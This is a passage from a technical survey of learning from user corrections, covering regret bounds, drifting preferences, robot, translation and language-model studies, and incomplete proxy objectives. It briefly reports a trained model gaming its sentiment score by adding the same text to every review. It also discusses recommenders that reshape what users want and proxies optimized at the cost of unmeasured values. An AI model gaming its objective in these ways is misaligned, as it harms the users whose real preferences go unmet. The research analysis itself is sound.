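Scheduled restarts can also handle steady drift. If the system resets the preference perceptron every L rounds and there is no slack, applying the first bound in this section to each period gives an average regret of at most (2R/α)(‖w*‖/√L + v√L). This bound is smallest at L = ‖w*‖/v. At v = 0.001, that is a restart every 2,000 rounds, and the bound is again 3.6.

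Wang and Amani Geshnigani describe a similar method by Besbes and colleagues, whose bound depends on how much the loss functions change between rounds. That bound is of little use for corrections because the coactive loss depends on the context as well as the user, so it can change completely from one request to the next even if the user's utility stays the same.

If the user's utility changes without warning, the system needs a guarantee that holds over every interval, including the one that starts just after a change. *Minimizing Dynamic Regret and Adaptive Regret Simultaneously* (Zhang, Lu and Yang, 2020) gives an algorithm that bounds dynamic regret over any interval. The reduction works on each interval separately, so such a guarantee also holds when the system learns from corrections.

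### Moods and contexts

A user whose tastes vary from day to day may have a very long path length even if those tastes show no lasting change. Suppose a random mood shifts the user's weights by 0.1 in one direction or the other each round. The average movement is 0.1 per round, and the drift bound levels off at about 36, which is too large to be useful. No algorithm can track such random shifts. Wang and Amani Geshnigani illustrate this with a target that jumps between −1 and 1 on a coin flip. The best a learner can do is stay at 0 and lose 1 every round, while a comparator that knows each flip loses nothing.

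It is better to treat the user's lasting weights as fixed and count the moods as slack. A shift of 0.1 changes the utility difference between two outputs by at most 2R · 0.1 = 2. With α = 0.5, the shift adds at most 3 units of slack per round, so the regret floor is at most 6. Regret is now measured against what the user wants in general rather than what they want today.

Some apparent changes in utility depend on context that the system could observe. If a user wants short films on weekdays and long ones at weekends, the feature map can include each attribute twice, once for weekdays and once for weekends. A single w* then describes the user, and its length grows from 2 to at most 2.83. The first bound for the recommender rises from 80/√T to 113/√T and still goes to zero as T grows.

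An evaluator can tell drift from mood by asking users to correct the same saved outputs twice within a week and again several months later. Differences between the two corrections made within a week reflect mood or error, and any additional difference after several months suggests drift.

### Changing preferences in dueling bandits and language models

Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, bound dynamic regret when preferences change and the feedback is only a comparison between two of K options. If preferences switch abruptly S times over T rounds, the bound is of order √(SKT), up to logarithms. If they change gradually, with total variation V_T, it is of order V_T^(1/3)K^(1/3)T^(2/3). For a steady variation of v per round, the bound on average regret per round is therefore of order (Kv)^(1/3), so ten times less drift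 reduces it only by a factor of about 2.2.

Earlier work of this kind assumed that the learner knew the amount of change in advance. *ANACONDA* (2022) drops this assumption and points out that a change in the ranking of two poor options shouldn't make learning much harder. Path length can also overstate the difficulty, because it counts movements of the weights that never change which output is best.

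Lu, Jadav and colleagues (2026) study a system that tunes a continuous setting in *Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback*. In each round, the system tries two settings close to its current one, on opposite sides, and receives a noisy answer about which is better. Its dynamic regret is at most of order T^(3/4)√(1 + P_T/D). The method doesn't require knowing P_T, but it does require knowing how strongly the answers respond to small differences in loss. The bound guarantees that average regret goes to zero only if P_T grows more slowly than √T. Under steady drift, the bound on average regret grows with T, whereas the one for coactive learning levels off.

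Language-model developers usually fit a model to a stored set of comparisons, which may span years. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The modified version, NS-DPO, multiplies a comparison's weight by a factor γ for each time step since the comparison was made. With γ = 0.95, a comparison loses half its weight in about 14 steps.

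The theory covers models whose preferences depend on a weighted sum of features, and it requires a known limit B_T on the path length and enough data from every time step. For n comparisons and d features, the expected loss under the latest preferences is of order d·B_T^(1/2)·n^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors. As with the bound of Lu and colleagues, the guarantee improves with more data only if the total drift grows more slowly than the square root of the amount of data.

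Son and colleagues tested NS-DPO on Llama-2-7b with simulated drift over 100 time steps, measuring how often the trained model ranked two responses correctly by the final preferences. In one test, the labels switched from one reward model to another at step 51, 66 or 81. When the switch came late and reversed most of the labels, NS-DPO was up to 20% more accurate than methods that ignored time. When the switch reversed 70% of the labels or fewer, NS-DPO and ordinary DPO performed about equally. In another test, the preferences moved gradually from survey answers in the United States to those in Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO scored above 60%, compared with about 55% for the methods that ignored time. Adding the date to the prompt didn't help ordinary DPO much. These experiments show that discounting old data works when drift is known to be present, but they didn't measure how fast real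 users' preferences change.

### Drift that the system causes

All of these bounds assume that the system's choices do not affect the drift. Lu and colleagues make this explicit by assuming that the sequence of losses is fixed before the system makes any random choices. A recommender can violate this assumption by changing what its users want.

Suppose a user values all four attributes equally, and a recommender keeps showing them (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) until they care only about revenue and engagement. The user's weights have moved from (1, 1, 1, 1) to (1.41, 1.41, 0, 0), a path length of only about 1.5. The output has a utility of 20 and no regret under the new weights, but under the old weights its utility is 14.14 and the user still loses 5.86 every round.

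The inequality for gradient descent with bounded weights still holds here, because it covers any path the user's weights take. But low regret no longer shows that the system adapted to the user, since the user's preferences may have shifted to match the system. The path length also depends on what the system presents, so a drift rate measured with one recommender may not hold for another.

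## What happened when the method was used on people's corrections

Researchers have trained robots, translation systems and language models on corrections, but each application differs in some way from the setting the theorems assume. Most of the experiments used simulated users with a programmed utility, because researchers need the user's utility to compute regret and can't observe it directly in a real person.

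### Robot arms

In *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016) taught two robots how people want objects moved. An ordinary planner can avoid collisions, but people also mind if a robot swings a knife past them or carries water over a laptop. In each round, the robot receives a task, such as moving an egg carton across a checkout counter, and proposes a trajectory, a complete path for its arm. The user can watch several candidates in a simulator and click on one that is better than the robot's first choice, or move a single point of the path by guiding the arm by hand or dragging the point on a screen.

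The feature map has 75 attributes of the motion, including the arm's posture, the object's tilt and its distance from nearby surfaces. Further attributes describe pairs of objects, such as a liquid passing above an electronic device. The robot learns with the preference perceptron, and Jain and colleagues prove the usual regret bound for it, including the version for corrections that are informative only in expectation.

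There are too many trajectories for the exact search that the proof assumes, so the robot samples some and takes the best. If the user clicks on another candidate, the proof still works, because the correction comes from the same sample. But if every candidate is bad, the shortfall in the user's correction becomes slack. Moving a point of the path solves this problem, but the corrected trajectory then lies outside the sample. That trajectory may already score higher than the robot's choice on the robot's own estimate, as with the locally optimal plans of Goetschalckx and colleagues, and the proof doesn't allow this.

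Experts rated 3,400 trajectories from 35 household tasks and 16 checkout tasks on a scale from 1 to 5. To test the method, the researchers divided the rating of the robot's top trajectory by the best rating available and averaged the result over 20 corrections.

| Method | Checkout | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Preference perceptron | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Planner with hand-written preferences | 0.57 | 0.44 |
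| Learner that treats every correction as the best possible trajectory | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Planner that only avoids collisions | 0.40 | 0.38 |

The third method also learned from corrections, but it treated them as perfect examples and accumulated contradictions. This supports the central idea of coactive learning, that a system should assume only that a correction is an improvement.

In a small user study, five students trained one robot on ten checkout tasks, and two more trained the other on household tasks. They kept correcting the robots until they were satisfied. Each checkout task took an average of about three clicks on a better candidate, two adjustments of the arm and 5.5 minutes.

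The theorem can't explain such fast learning. After five rounds without slack, the bound on average regret is 2R‖w*‖/(α√5), while the regret in any single round is at most 2R‖w*‖. The bound is therefore below that maximum only if α is above 0.45, and even at α = 1 it allows an average regret of 45% of the maximum.

The students also stopped before the trajectories were perfect. The five who trained the checkout robot rated their own results 3.8 out of 5 on average, and two of them rated other students' results higher than their own on average. With so few people this is weak evidence, but it suggests that users can be satisfied while some regret remains. The gap between being satisfied and having no regret is treated as slack in the theorem.

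### One analysis for several kinds of correction

A person might correct a robot by steering it, by choosing between two options or by telling it to avoid doors. Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa (2021), in *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback*, analyse all of these together. They convert each piece of feedback into a pseudo-loss, which gives every available action a cost that the robot can compute. Two conditions connect this to the teacher's true loss:

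- Taking the action with the lowest pseudo-loss would recover at least a fraction α of the round's regret.
- The pseudo-loss that the robot would save by switching to that action is at least as large as the true loss it would save.

The robot then learns weights by minimizing a convex loss that is never smaller than the pseudo-loss. If the total convex loss for some fixed weights is of order √T, any standard online algorithm gives a cumulative regret of order √T/α.

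This last requirement fails for coactive learning itself. Schmittle and colleagues show that even the best fixed weights can have a total loss proportional to T, so their general argument does not rule out the user losing a constant amount in every round. They recover the √T bound only by using Shivaswamy and Joachims's proof for the linear case. Anyone applying the general theorem to a new kind of correction therefore has to check this requirement first.

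The experiments used a simulated car that drove through three houses, choosing from 64 short paths at each step. Three programs acted as teachers, correcting the car to keep it on its route and away from doors, stairs or chairs. Showing the car the right path took the fewest corrections in every house. Which of the other two kinds of feedback came second depended on the task.

A teacher intervened only if the car's choice was bad enough to exceed a set threshold. The researchers varied this threshold between 0 and 1 for the teacher who disliked stairs and chairs. The car learned the desired behaviour at low thresholds, but at high ones it followed its route and ignored the stairs and chairs. The corrections became less frequent because the teacher tolerated the remaining errors, so someone who tracked only the number of corrections could have concluded that the car had learned its task.

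The researchers also added random noise to the judgments of the teacher who disliked doors. The car still did the task well when the noise had a standard deviation of 1, but it ignored doors when the standard deviation was 2.

### A robot without a feature map

In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) replace the weighted sum with a neural network that maps the robot's state directly to a reward. They train the network to score a person's trajectory higher than slightly altered copies of it, then use an optimizer to search for the trajectory with the highest total reward. The paper proves no regret bound for this method, but it can measure regret directly because the researchers chose the tasks and wrote down a true reward for each.

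Fifteen people each taught a robot arm one of three tasks, such as carrying a cup close to the table. They gave six pieces of feedback to each of four learning methods. The new method received two demonstrations, two corrections and two rankings of the robot's attempts. Its regret was significantly lower than that of all three alternatives on one task and of two alternatives on the others. In earlier tests with simulated teachers, combining the three kinds of feedback had worked better than using one or two of them.

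In another simulation, Mehta and Losey compared the network with a linear coactive learner, giving each one demonstration and 19 corrections. When the learners received every relevant feature, the coactive learner matched the network on two tasks and beat it on the third. When one feature was missing, the network did better on two tasks and there was no significant difference on the third. The coactive learner had treated every correction as evidence about the only feature it had. The linear method therefore learns more from each correction when its feature map is complete, while the network can cope with an incomplete map but lacks the regret guarantee.

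The network still depends on the quality of the feedback. Mehta and Losey assume that people's input is, on average, better than the alternatives. This fails, in their example, when a teacher can't reach across a table and so always stops the robot arm short of the far side. More demonstrations would only repeat the error, though the same person could still rank two trajectories that reach the far side.

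### Post-edited translations

People often correct machine translations before using them. *Coactive Learning for Interactive Machine Translation* (Sokolov, Riezler and Cohen, 2015) adapts the preference perceptron to systems that build a translation out of phrases. These systems can produce the same English sentence in several ways, depending on how they divide a French sentence and match its parts to English phrases. Each way, called a derivation, has its own features. A correction includes only the finished sentence and not its derivation, so its features are unknown.

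Their algorithm picks the derivation of the corrected sentence that scores highest under the current weights. It then makes the usual update, multiplied by the distance between this derivation and that of the system's own translation. If D_T is the sum of the squared distances, then

average regret ≤ (1/(αT)) · Σξ_t + 2R‖w*‖√D_T/(αT)

When every distance is 1, this is the original bound. Smaller distances reduce √D_T, but they also reduce α, because the paper multiplies the user's gain by the distance in its definition of α-informative corrections. If every distance were 0.5, both would be half as large and the bound wouldn't change. Any improvement has to come from distances that differ between rounds. In the experiments, learning was faster with the multiplied updates.

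The proof also assumes that the system could have produced the corrected sentence itself. A translator who types a phrase the system doesn't have violates this assumption. Sokolov and colleagues suggest that light edits may be preferable to full ones partly for this reason.

Researchers tested the algorithm on 10,881 French sentences with machine translations that people had corrected. They used 2,000 of these corrections to fit a weight vector, which they treated as w*. In the learning experiments, a program supplied the corrections instead of people, by searching the system's 1,000 best translations for one that was α-informative under those weights. Average regret fell towards a low level for α = 0.1, 0.5 and 1. As in the simulations of Shivaswamy and Joachims, the difference in regret between the weakest and strongest corrections was much smaller than the tenfold difference in the bound.

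The human corrections served as a check on this simulated utility. For 5,725 sentences, the program found a translation that met the condition with α = 0.1. The table shows whether that translation was closer to the human version than the system's original output was.

| Distance to the human correction | Condition met (5,725 sentences) | Slack needed (1,155 sentences) |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 52% | 33% |
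| Unchanged | 24% | 21% |
| Larger | 24% | 47% |

In about a quarter of the cases with no slack, raising the simulated utility moved the translation away from what a person had written. Some of these translations may have been just as good, since a sentence has many acceptable translations. But the bound limits regret under the fitted weights, so it is relevant to a translator only to the extent that those weights are.

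### Edits to a language model's drafts

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, leave the language model unchanged and store what they learn as text. Their framework, PRELUDE, assumes that a preference such as "bullet points, brief" explains a user's edits in a given context. Their algorithm, CIPHER, works as follows:

1. It finds the past requests most similar to the new one and merges the preferences it inferred from them.
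2. It adds the merged preference to the prompt, and the model writes a draft.
3. If the user makes substantial edits, it asks the model which preference would explain them, and stores the answer.
4. If the user changes little or nothing, it stores the preference that it has just used.

If a user overlooks a problem, step 4 therefore stores the preference behind that draft as if it were correct.

The paper gives no regret bound for CIPHER, but it measures total edit distance in tokens. GPT-4 wrote the drafts and simulated the user, who had a different hidden preference for each type of document. The table gives the total over 200 documents for the best version of CIPHER in each task.

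| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference for all documents, updated continually | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| CIPHER | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| Told the true preference | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. Some editing was unavoidable, since it remained even when the model received the true preference. Of the avoidable edits, CIPHER removed about 37% for summaries and 78% for emails. For summaries, using a single preference for all documents was worse than learning nothing, because a style that suited one type of document made another worse.

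The inferred preferences were often wrong. In the email task, the version of CIPHER that needed the fewest edits inferred a preference closest to the true one in only 36% of rounds, compared with 25% for guessing.

Gao and colleagues also ran two small tests with people. In the first, seven raters compared 15 pairs of summaries and preferred CIPHER's to the best competing method's in 73% of the pairs. In the second, three people edited summaries to fit a preference the researchers gave them. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77% of those from a model that knew the preference. The editors were following instructions, so the second test shows whether CIPHER can satisfy an assigned preference, not whether it can discover a person's own.

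If developers can retrain the model, one edit supports three kinds of training. Misra and colleagues compare them:

- The model can imitate the edited text, which works badly if the user improved the draft only partly.
- It can learn that the edited text is better than the draft, as in coactive learning.
- It can learn to predict how much users will edit a draft, and then produce drafts that need less editing.

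They derive bounds for all three and find that the best choice depends on the users, the data and the model. They therefore train several models on stored edits and let a bandit algorithm choose between them during use, based on how much the current user edits. Choosing between a few finished models takes far fewer rounds than retraining one, but the result can't be better than the models available. On tasks adapted from those of Gao and colleagues, again with simulated users, this combination did better than any single kind of training. It also adapted when the test users differed from those who had supplied the edits.

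### When a network replaces the linear rule

Tucker and colleagues prove a regret bound that applies to any learner, including a language model:

average regret ≤ (1/(αT)) · Σξ_t + L_T/(αT)

L_T is the learner's total loss on the pairs of drafts and corrections. In any round where the model scores its own draft above the correction, the loss is the utility that the correction added. If this happens in every round, L_T is the total improvement that the user made.

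The theorem is therefore step 4 of the preference perceptron's proof, without step 3's limit on total improvement. For a neural network, the theorem doesn't rule out the user improving every output by one unit forever, unless someone can show that L_T grows more slowly than T. Tucker and colleagues say that we can't expect a closed formula like the perceptron's for complex networks.

The perceptron's limit is hard to replace with one for a neural network because its proof relies on a fixed feature map. Each training step in a network changes the features along with the weights, so training on one correction can alter or undo what the network learned from another.

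A second problem is choosing the output, because no language model can search all possible texts for the one with the highest score. CoRLL, the algorithm of Tucker and colleagues, samples k drafts and presents the one that the model scores highest. In a test with a small model, k = 3 was better than k = 1, and larger values added little. The experiments with large models used k = 1, so the user received a random draft.

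A model may score its own random draft lower than the user's correction. Tucker and colleagues regard such a correction as merely uninformative, because the model already ranks the pair correctly. But the user has still lost utility, and the round lowers L_T as Tucker and colleagues define it. A model that scores good text highly but rarely writes it could therefore have low L_T and high regret.

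The training method also changes what regret measures. CoRLL updates the model by DPO, which penalizes departures from an earlier version of the model to keep its language fluent. Misra and colleagues include this penalty in their definition of regret, so a model with no regret by that definition may still lose some utility by staying close to the earlier version. Their bounds also assume that training can produce the best model under this definition. For the method that predicts editing effort, they analyse a cautious version that they call computationally impractical.

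CoRLL still learned in practice. Summaries from the model it trained beat the untrained model's 67% of the time, compared with 56% for a model that learned from choices between two of its own drafts. For an assistant, the figures were 59% and 54%. Summaries improved even when the simulated user rewrote only the last five tokens (pieces of words) of each draft. These results support the method, but we can't infer from them how much utility a user would lose with another model or task.

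The table compares what each work proved with what it tested.

| Work | What the proof covers | What the experiments used | Who gave the corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | linear score, exact search | linear score, sampled trajectories | seven students in the user study |
| Schmittle and colleagues | any feedback that meets their conditions | linear score, 64 options | programs |
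| Mehta and Losey | no regret bound | neural network | 15 people, and programs |
| Sokolov and colleagues | linear score, corrections within the system's reach | linear score, 1,000 candidates | a program |
| Gao and colleagues | no regret bound | unchanged GPT-4 with stored preferences | GPT-4, and three people |
| Tucker and colleagues | any learner, but with an unknown loss in the bound | language models with up to 13 billion parameters | a language model |
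| Misra and colleagues | idealized training, best model within reach | retrained language models | simulated users |

### Long use, side effects and hidden faults

The people in these studies taught for only minutes, giving about five corrections per task in one robot study and six pieces of feedback per method in the other. The longer runs, with 200 documents for CIPHER and more than 80,000 comparisons for CoRLL, used simulated users whose preferences never changed. The experiments therefore don't test the bounds for drifting preferences, or whether people still correct carefully after a thousand drafts.

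Mistakes also had few lasting consequences. The students who trained robot arms watched each trajectory in a simulator before deciding how to correct it. When the simulated car got stuck after a collision, the researchers returned it to the start without resetting what it had learned.

Most of the simulations scored the system with the same utility that had produced the corrections, so side effects that the utility didn't measure couldn't show up in the results. In Gao and colleagues' simulation, the user checked only the style of a summary, so a summary in the right style that contained a false statement would have needed no edits and received no penalty.

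Tucker and colleagues encountered a side effect of this kind when they trained a simulated expert to write positive film reviews. At first they scored it only on positive sentiment, and it learned to add the same text to every review. When they noticed this, they added fluency to the score. Mehta and Losey warn that their robot could learn movements unsafe for people nearby unless its designers set limits in advance.

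Finally, the users could judge what they were correcting. Simulated users compared outputs by their exact utility, sometimes with added noise, and people corrected things they could see, such as a robot arm's path or a summary's format. Nobody had to correct a program with a hidden bug or a report whose sources they couldn't check. None of the studies estimated α or slack for a real person, even on these easier tasks.

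## What happens when the objective leaves out something the user values

All of the bounds so far assume that the feature map contains everything the user values. To see what a missing attribute does to the guarantee, we can split the user's utility into two parts:

U(x, y) = w*_m·φ_m(x, y) + w*_u·φ_u(x, y)

The first part covers the mentioned attributes, which the system measures, and the second covers the unmentioned ones.

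### The perceptron bound with missing attributes

The derivation below repeats the preference perceptron's proof for a system that sees only φ_m, while regret still counts the user's whole utility. Let η_t be the utility that the correction in round t restores through unmentioned attributes:

η_t = w*_u·(φ_u(x_t, ȳ_t) − φ_u(x_t, y_t))

Step 1 of the proof doesn't change, because the system still presents the output that scores highest on the features it has. If R_m is the largest length of φ_m, the weights have a length of at most 2R_m√T after T rounds. Step 2 does change. The inner product of w*_m with the final weights now adds up only the part of each improvement that the system can measure, which is the gain minus η_t. Steps 3 and 4 then give

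average regret ≤ (1/(αT)) · Σξ_t + 2R_m‖w*_m‖/(α√T) + (1/(αT)) · Ση_t

The first two terms are the familiar ones, but the third need not shrink with more rounds. If the system neglects diversity in every round and the user adds it back every time, η_t stays about the same.

In this bound, η_t has the same effect as slack, but the user can't reduce it by making corrections more carefully. Restoring the unmentioned attributes more fully makes η_t larger. It can be negative when a correction improves the mentioned attributes at the expense of the others.

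Some omissions are harmless. If the unmentioned attributes are the same in every available output, η_t is zero. Omitting an attribute is also harmless if it is a fixed weighted sum of measured ones. For example, if diversity always equalled half of engagement, a weight of 1.5 on engagement would account for both. That would hold until a system able to produce a wider range of outputs found some in which diversity was not half of engagement.

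### A recommender that never settles

Suppose the content recommender measures only revenue and engagement and starts with a weight of 1 on each. In every round the user returns the best possible state, (5, 5, 5, 5), so α is 1 and there is no slack. The two weights stay equal, so the table lists one number for both.

| Round | Weight | Revenue and engagement in the output | Change to each in the correction |
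|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7.07 | −2.07 |
| 2 | −1.07 | 0 | +5 |
| 3 | 3.93 | 7.07 | −2.07 |
| 4 | 1.86 | 7.07 | −2.07 |
| 5 | −0.21 | 0 | +5 |
| 6 | 4.79 | 7.07 | −2.07 |

In round 1, the user lowers revenue and engagement only to make room for diversity and well-being, which share the same budget. The system doesn't measure what the user gained. It sees only that the preferred output has less revenue and engagement, so it infers that both are bad and cuts them to zero. When the user restores them, their weights become positive, and the system again leaves no room for diversity and well-being. Their weight keeps moving between −2.07 and 5.

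When the weight is positive, regret is 5.86. When it is negative, the system's score doesn't depend on diversity and well-being, so those two features could take any feasible values. If the output is (0, 0, 7.07, 7.07), regret is again 5.86. If it is (0, 0, 0, 0), regret is 20. Over many rounds the weight is negative about 29% of the time, so the long-run average regret is between 5.86 and 10. Early averages can be higher, up to 12.93 after two rounds. The average of η_t approaches the same value as the average regret, so the third term of the bound accounts for the whole long-run loss.

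A better learning algorithm wouldn't solve this. When both weights are nonzero, the highest-scoring output has revenue and engagement at the edge of their feasible range, but the user wants values of 5 and 5, which lie inside that range. With these two features, regret is at least 5.86 for any such weights.

Weaker corrections delay the problem and make it harder to notice. If the user returns (7, 7, 1, 1) each time, every correction lowers the weights by only 0.07. The outputs stay the same for 15 rounds, then revenue and engagement fall to zero in round 16.

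### When optimizing an incomplete proxy makes things worse

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study missing attributes in a setting where the robot does no learning. A human gives the robot a fixed proxy objective that increases with only some of the attributes the human values. The robot then changes the state of the world in small steps to raise the proxy as high as possible. They prove in Theorem 1 that if the state settles, every attribute left out of the proxy ends at its lower limit, because until then the robot could still raise the proxy by trading some of that attribute for one the proxy includes.

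In the recommender those limits are 0, so the final loss is 5.86. Theorem 2 covers lower limits. Its condition is that, for every utility level u, the feasible states worth at least u form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. By the theorem, this condition holds if and only if, for every u, every incomplete proxy and every unmentioned attribute, there is a threshold such that full optimization drives utility down to u or less when the attribute's lower limit is below it. Since u can be any number, the loss under this condition grows without bound as the limit is lowered.

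For example, suppose utility is a + b, the feasible states satisfy e^a + e^b ≤ 2, and the proxy includes only a. Utility is highest at (a, b) = (0, 0), where it equals 0.

| Lower limit of b | Highest possible a | Utility there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.490 | −0.51 |
| −5 | 0.690 | −4.31 |
| −10 | 0.693 | −9.31 |

Between the last two rows, the proxy rises by 0.003 and the user loses 5 units of utility.

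If the set of states with utility at least u is compact, one of those states has the highest proxy value. Lowering the unmentioned attribute slightly from that state frees resources to raise a mentioned one. If the lower limit permits this change, the new state has a higher proxy value than any state with utility at least u. A robot that gets close enough to the highest possible proxy value must therefore end up with utility below u, whatever algorithm it uses. Conversely, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if this set isn't compact for some u, they can construct a proxy that the robot can fully optimize while utility keeps returning to at least u.

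They also give conditions that are easier to check, using what they call an attribute's sensitivity:

sensitivity = (utility gained per unit of the attribute) / (budget used per unit of the attribute)

In the recommender, the user's sensitivity to an attribute at level s is 1/(2s), so the user cares most about the scarcest attribute. The compactness condition holds if each attribute's sensitivity never rises and tends to zero as the attribute grows, utility and budget are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and each unit of any attribute uses at least some minimum amount of budget.

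Theorem 2 describes the outcome at the end of optimization. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender simulation, which starts with high diversity and well-being, utility rises before it falls, so an incomplete proxy can be useful for a while. The theorem also requires that some attribute left out of the proxy can fall far enough to do serious harm, which is not the case in some applications.

### What a human can achieve by changing the proxy

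Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then look for ways to avoid this outcome, also assuming that utility is concave, the budget function is convex and both are smooth. One way is to have the robot leave the unmentioned attributes unchanged. If the proxy is the user's true utility with those attributes fixed at their current levels, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility (Proposition 2). This makes the robot safe, but it may not be useful. The state (1, 1, 7, 7) uses the whole budget, so a recommender that can't change diversity or well-being can't improve anything, even though regret is 4.

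Another option is to let the human step in at regular intervals, either to replace the proxy or to switch the robot off. By itself, this doesn't help in the worst case, because the robot might destroy a huge amount of well-being for a tiny increase in revenue before the human can react. The best worst-case strategy is therefore to switch the robot off immediately (Proposition 3).

The result improves if the robot is efficient, meaning it wastes no resources and lowers attributes outside the proxy only to raise those in it. By Theorem 3, if the proxy can hold J attributes and the human chooses the J with the highest sensitivities, any small change that raises the proxy also raises utility, because what the robot takes from the other attributes is worth less to the human than what it adds to the chosen ones.

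This guarantee applies only near the current state, so Proposition 4 limits how far the robot can move between interventions. If the robot's speed times the interval is small enough, the user can keep choosing new proxies, and utility rises each time. The process stops when the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive. With J = 2, this happens at (4, 4, 4, 7.21), where the first three attributes are equally scarce. Utility is then 19.21, so the user still loses 0.79.

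Proposition 5 removes this remaining loss by combining the two ideas. The proxy contains the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot keeps all the others constant. If the robot finishes each trade before the next intervention, the recommender reaches the best state in three steps:

| State | Attributes in the next proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 4, 4, 7.21) | revenue and well-being | 19.21 |
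| (5.83, 4, 4, 5.83) | engagement and revenue | 19.66 |
| (5, 5, 4, 5.83) | diversity and well-being | 19.83 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | none needed | 20 |

These results don't solve the missing-feature problem in coactive learning, because they assume a very different user. The human here knows the utility function well enough to rank all the attributes by sensitivity in the current state, and uses that knowledge to write each new proxy, whereas a coactive user only has to produce something better than the system's proposal. The robot also learns nothing, because each proxy replaces the last, and it would return to overoptimizing without a human to write the next one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove no rate, so Proposition 5 doesn't bound how many interventions are necessary or how much utility the human loses in the meantime.

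One advantage of this model over the regret bounds is that it includes lasting damage, because the state carries over from one intervention to the next. However, the model limits only how many attributes the proxy can contain at once and allows any attribute to be among them. The last step above requires the human to add community well-being to the proxy, which is impossible if nobody can measure it.

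### Asking why a correction is better

*Coactive Critiquing* adds missing attributes to the feature map during learning, because people often discover what they care about only when they see concrete options. Someone planning a holiday may not think of crowds until the system suggests a crowded town.

A designer could instead try to list every conceivable attribute in advance. With the exponentiated preference perceptron, a long list requires relatively few extra corrections, but combining basic attributes quickly produces too many to compute with, and the list would still omit any criterion that nobody anticipated.

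The algorithm runs the preference perceptron and adds two steps after each correction:

1. It checks whether any weight vector on the current features ranks every correction so far above the output it replaced.
2. If there is none, it asks the user why the latest correction is better. The answer, such as "I prefer indoor activities during winter", becomes a new feature with a weight of zero. The usual update follows.

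Because the new weight starts at zero, the correction still can't score higher than the output before the update. Step 1 of the perceptron's proof therefore remains valid, and the paper's Proposition 2 has the same form as the bound derived above:

average regret ≤ 2R‖w*‖/(α√T) + (1/(αT)) · Σ(ξ_t + η_t)

Now η_t counts only the attributes that the system still lacks in round t. If the system eventually acquires everything the user values, η_t is zero from then on and its average shrinks as 1/T. But the proposition doesn't guarantee that this will happen, or bound the number of questions needed.

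We use the recommender to show how the questions work. The user again returns (5, 5, 5, 5) every time, and we assume that the round 2 output fills diversity and well-being.

| Round | Output | Regret | Main reason the user gives, if asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 5.86 | not asked |
| 2 | (0, 0, 7.07, 7.07) | 5.86 | revenue or engagement |
| 3 | (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 5.86 | diversity |
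| 4 | (3.29, 3.29, 8.85, 0) | 4.57 | not asked |
| 5 | (6.90, 6.90, 2.22, 0) | 3.99 | well-being |
| 6 | (2.47, 2.47, 5.79, 7.37) | 1.91 | not asked |

After round 1, negative weights can still explain the user's corrections. The contradiction appears in round 2, but the user's honest answer to the system's question is an attribute the system already has. In round 4, well-being is missing from both the output and the feature map, but the system doesn't ask about it because a diversity weight between 0.83 and 0.89 times the others would explain every correction so far. If the user makes no errors, a contradiction proves that something is wrong. However, the feature map can be incomplete even when there is no contradiction.

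The opposite problem is that a user who makes mistakes can contradict themselves even when no feature is missing, and the system might then ask after every correction. The researchers didn't see this in their experiments. They also tried a rule that estimated whether a contradiction was more likely to come from a mistake or a missing feature, and it did no better.

All the users in those experiments were simulated. Each returned the smallest change that looked like an improvement, with some noise, and usually gave one of the main reasons for it. In the first experiment, the system had to find a user's favourite point on a grid of 10,000, where the user liked or disliked being inside each of 50 rectangles. Coactive learning with all 50 features reached a median loss of zero after 11 rounds. Coactive critiquing started with two features and took 41 rounds, by which time it had acquired about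 30. Learners restricted to a fixed subset containing 20% to 80% of the features never reached zero. Coactive critiquing overtook the 80% learner after 18 rounds with only 14 features, so the usefulness of the features evidently matters more than their number.

A system that asked only after a contradiction asked fewer questions than one that always asked or one that asked in a random 75% of rounds, and its losses fell between theirs.

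The second experiment involved planning trips between ten places in Trentino, Italy. Coactive critiquing needed about 50 rounds to match a learner that started with 60% of the features, and 50 rounds is a lot to ask of someone planning a holiday. By then, coactive critiquing had acquired about 20 features, while the other learner had about 75.

The method requires a user who can name at least one attribute that makes a significant difference between two given options, and an interface that turns the answer into something the system can compute. This conversion is easy for indoor activities in winter. For community well-being, the user can name the attribute, but the designers still lack a measure of it.

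### Corrections that a robot's features cannot explain

Someone who pushes a robot arm away from a laptop doesn't stop to give reasons, so a robot has to recognise a missing attribute from the push itself. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, compare the person's push u with the smallest push u' that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount. The robot's confidence that its features explain the correction is

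β = k/(2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u'‖²))

where k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ reflects how much people dislike effort. Suppose the robot measures only the cup's distance from the table. If the person pushes straight down, hardly any effort is wasted and confidence is high. If they push mostly sideways, a much smaller push would have had the same effect on the distance, so they probably wanted something else. A push of 5 units where 3 would have been enough gives about a thirteenth of the confidence that a push of 3.2 units gives.

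The robot then makes the ordinary update, scaled down by the probability that the correction was about something it measures. To relate this probability to β, the researchers told people what to correct and recorded their pushes.

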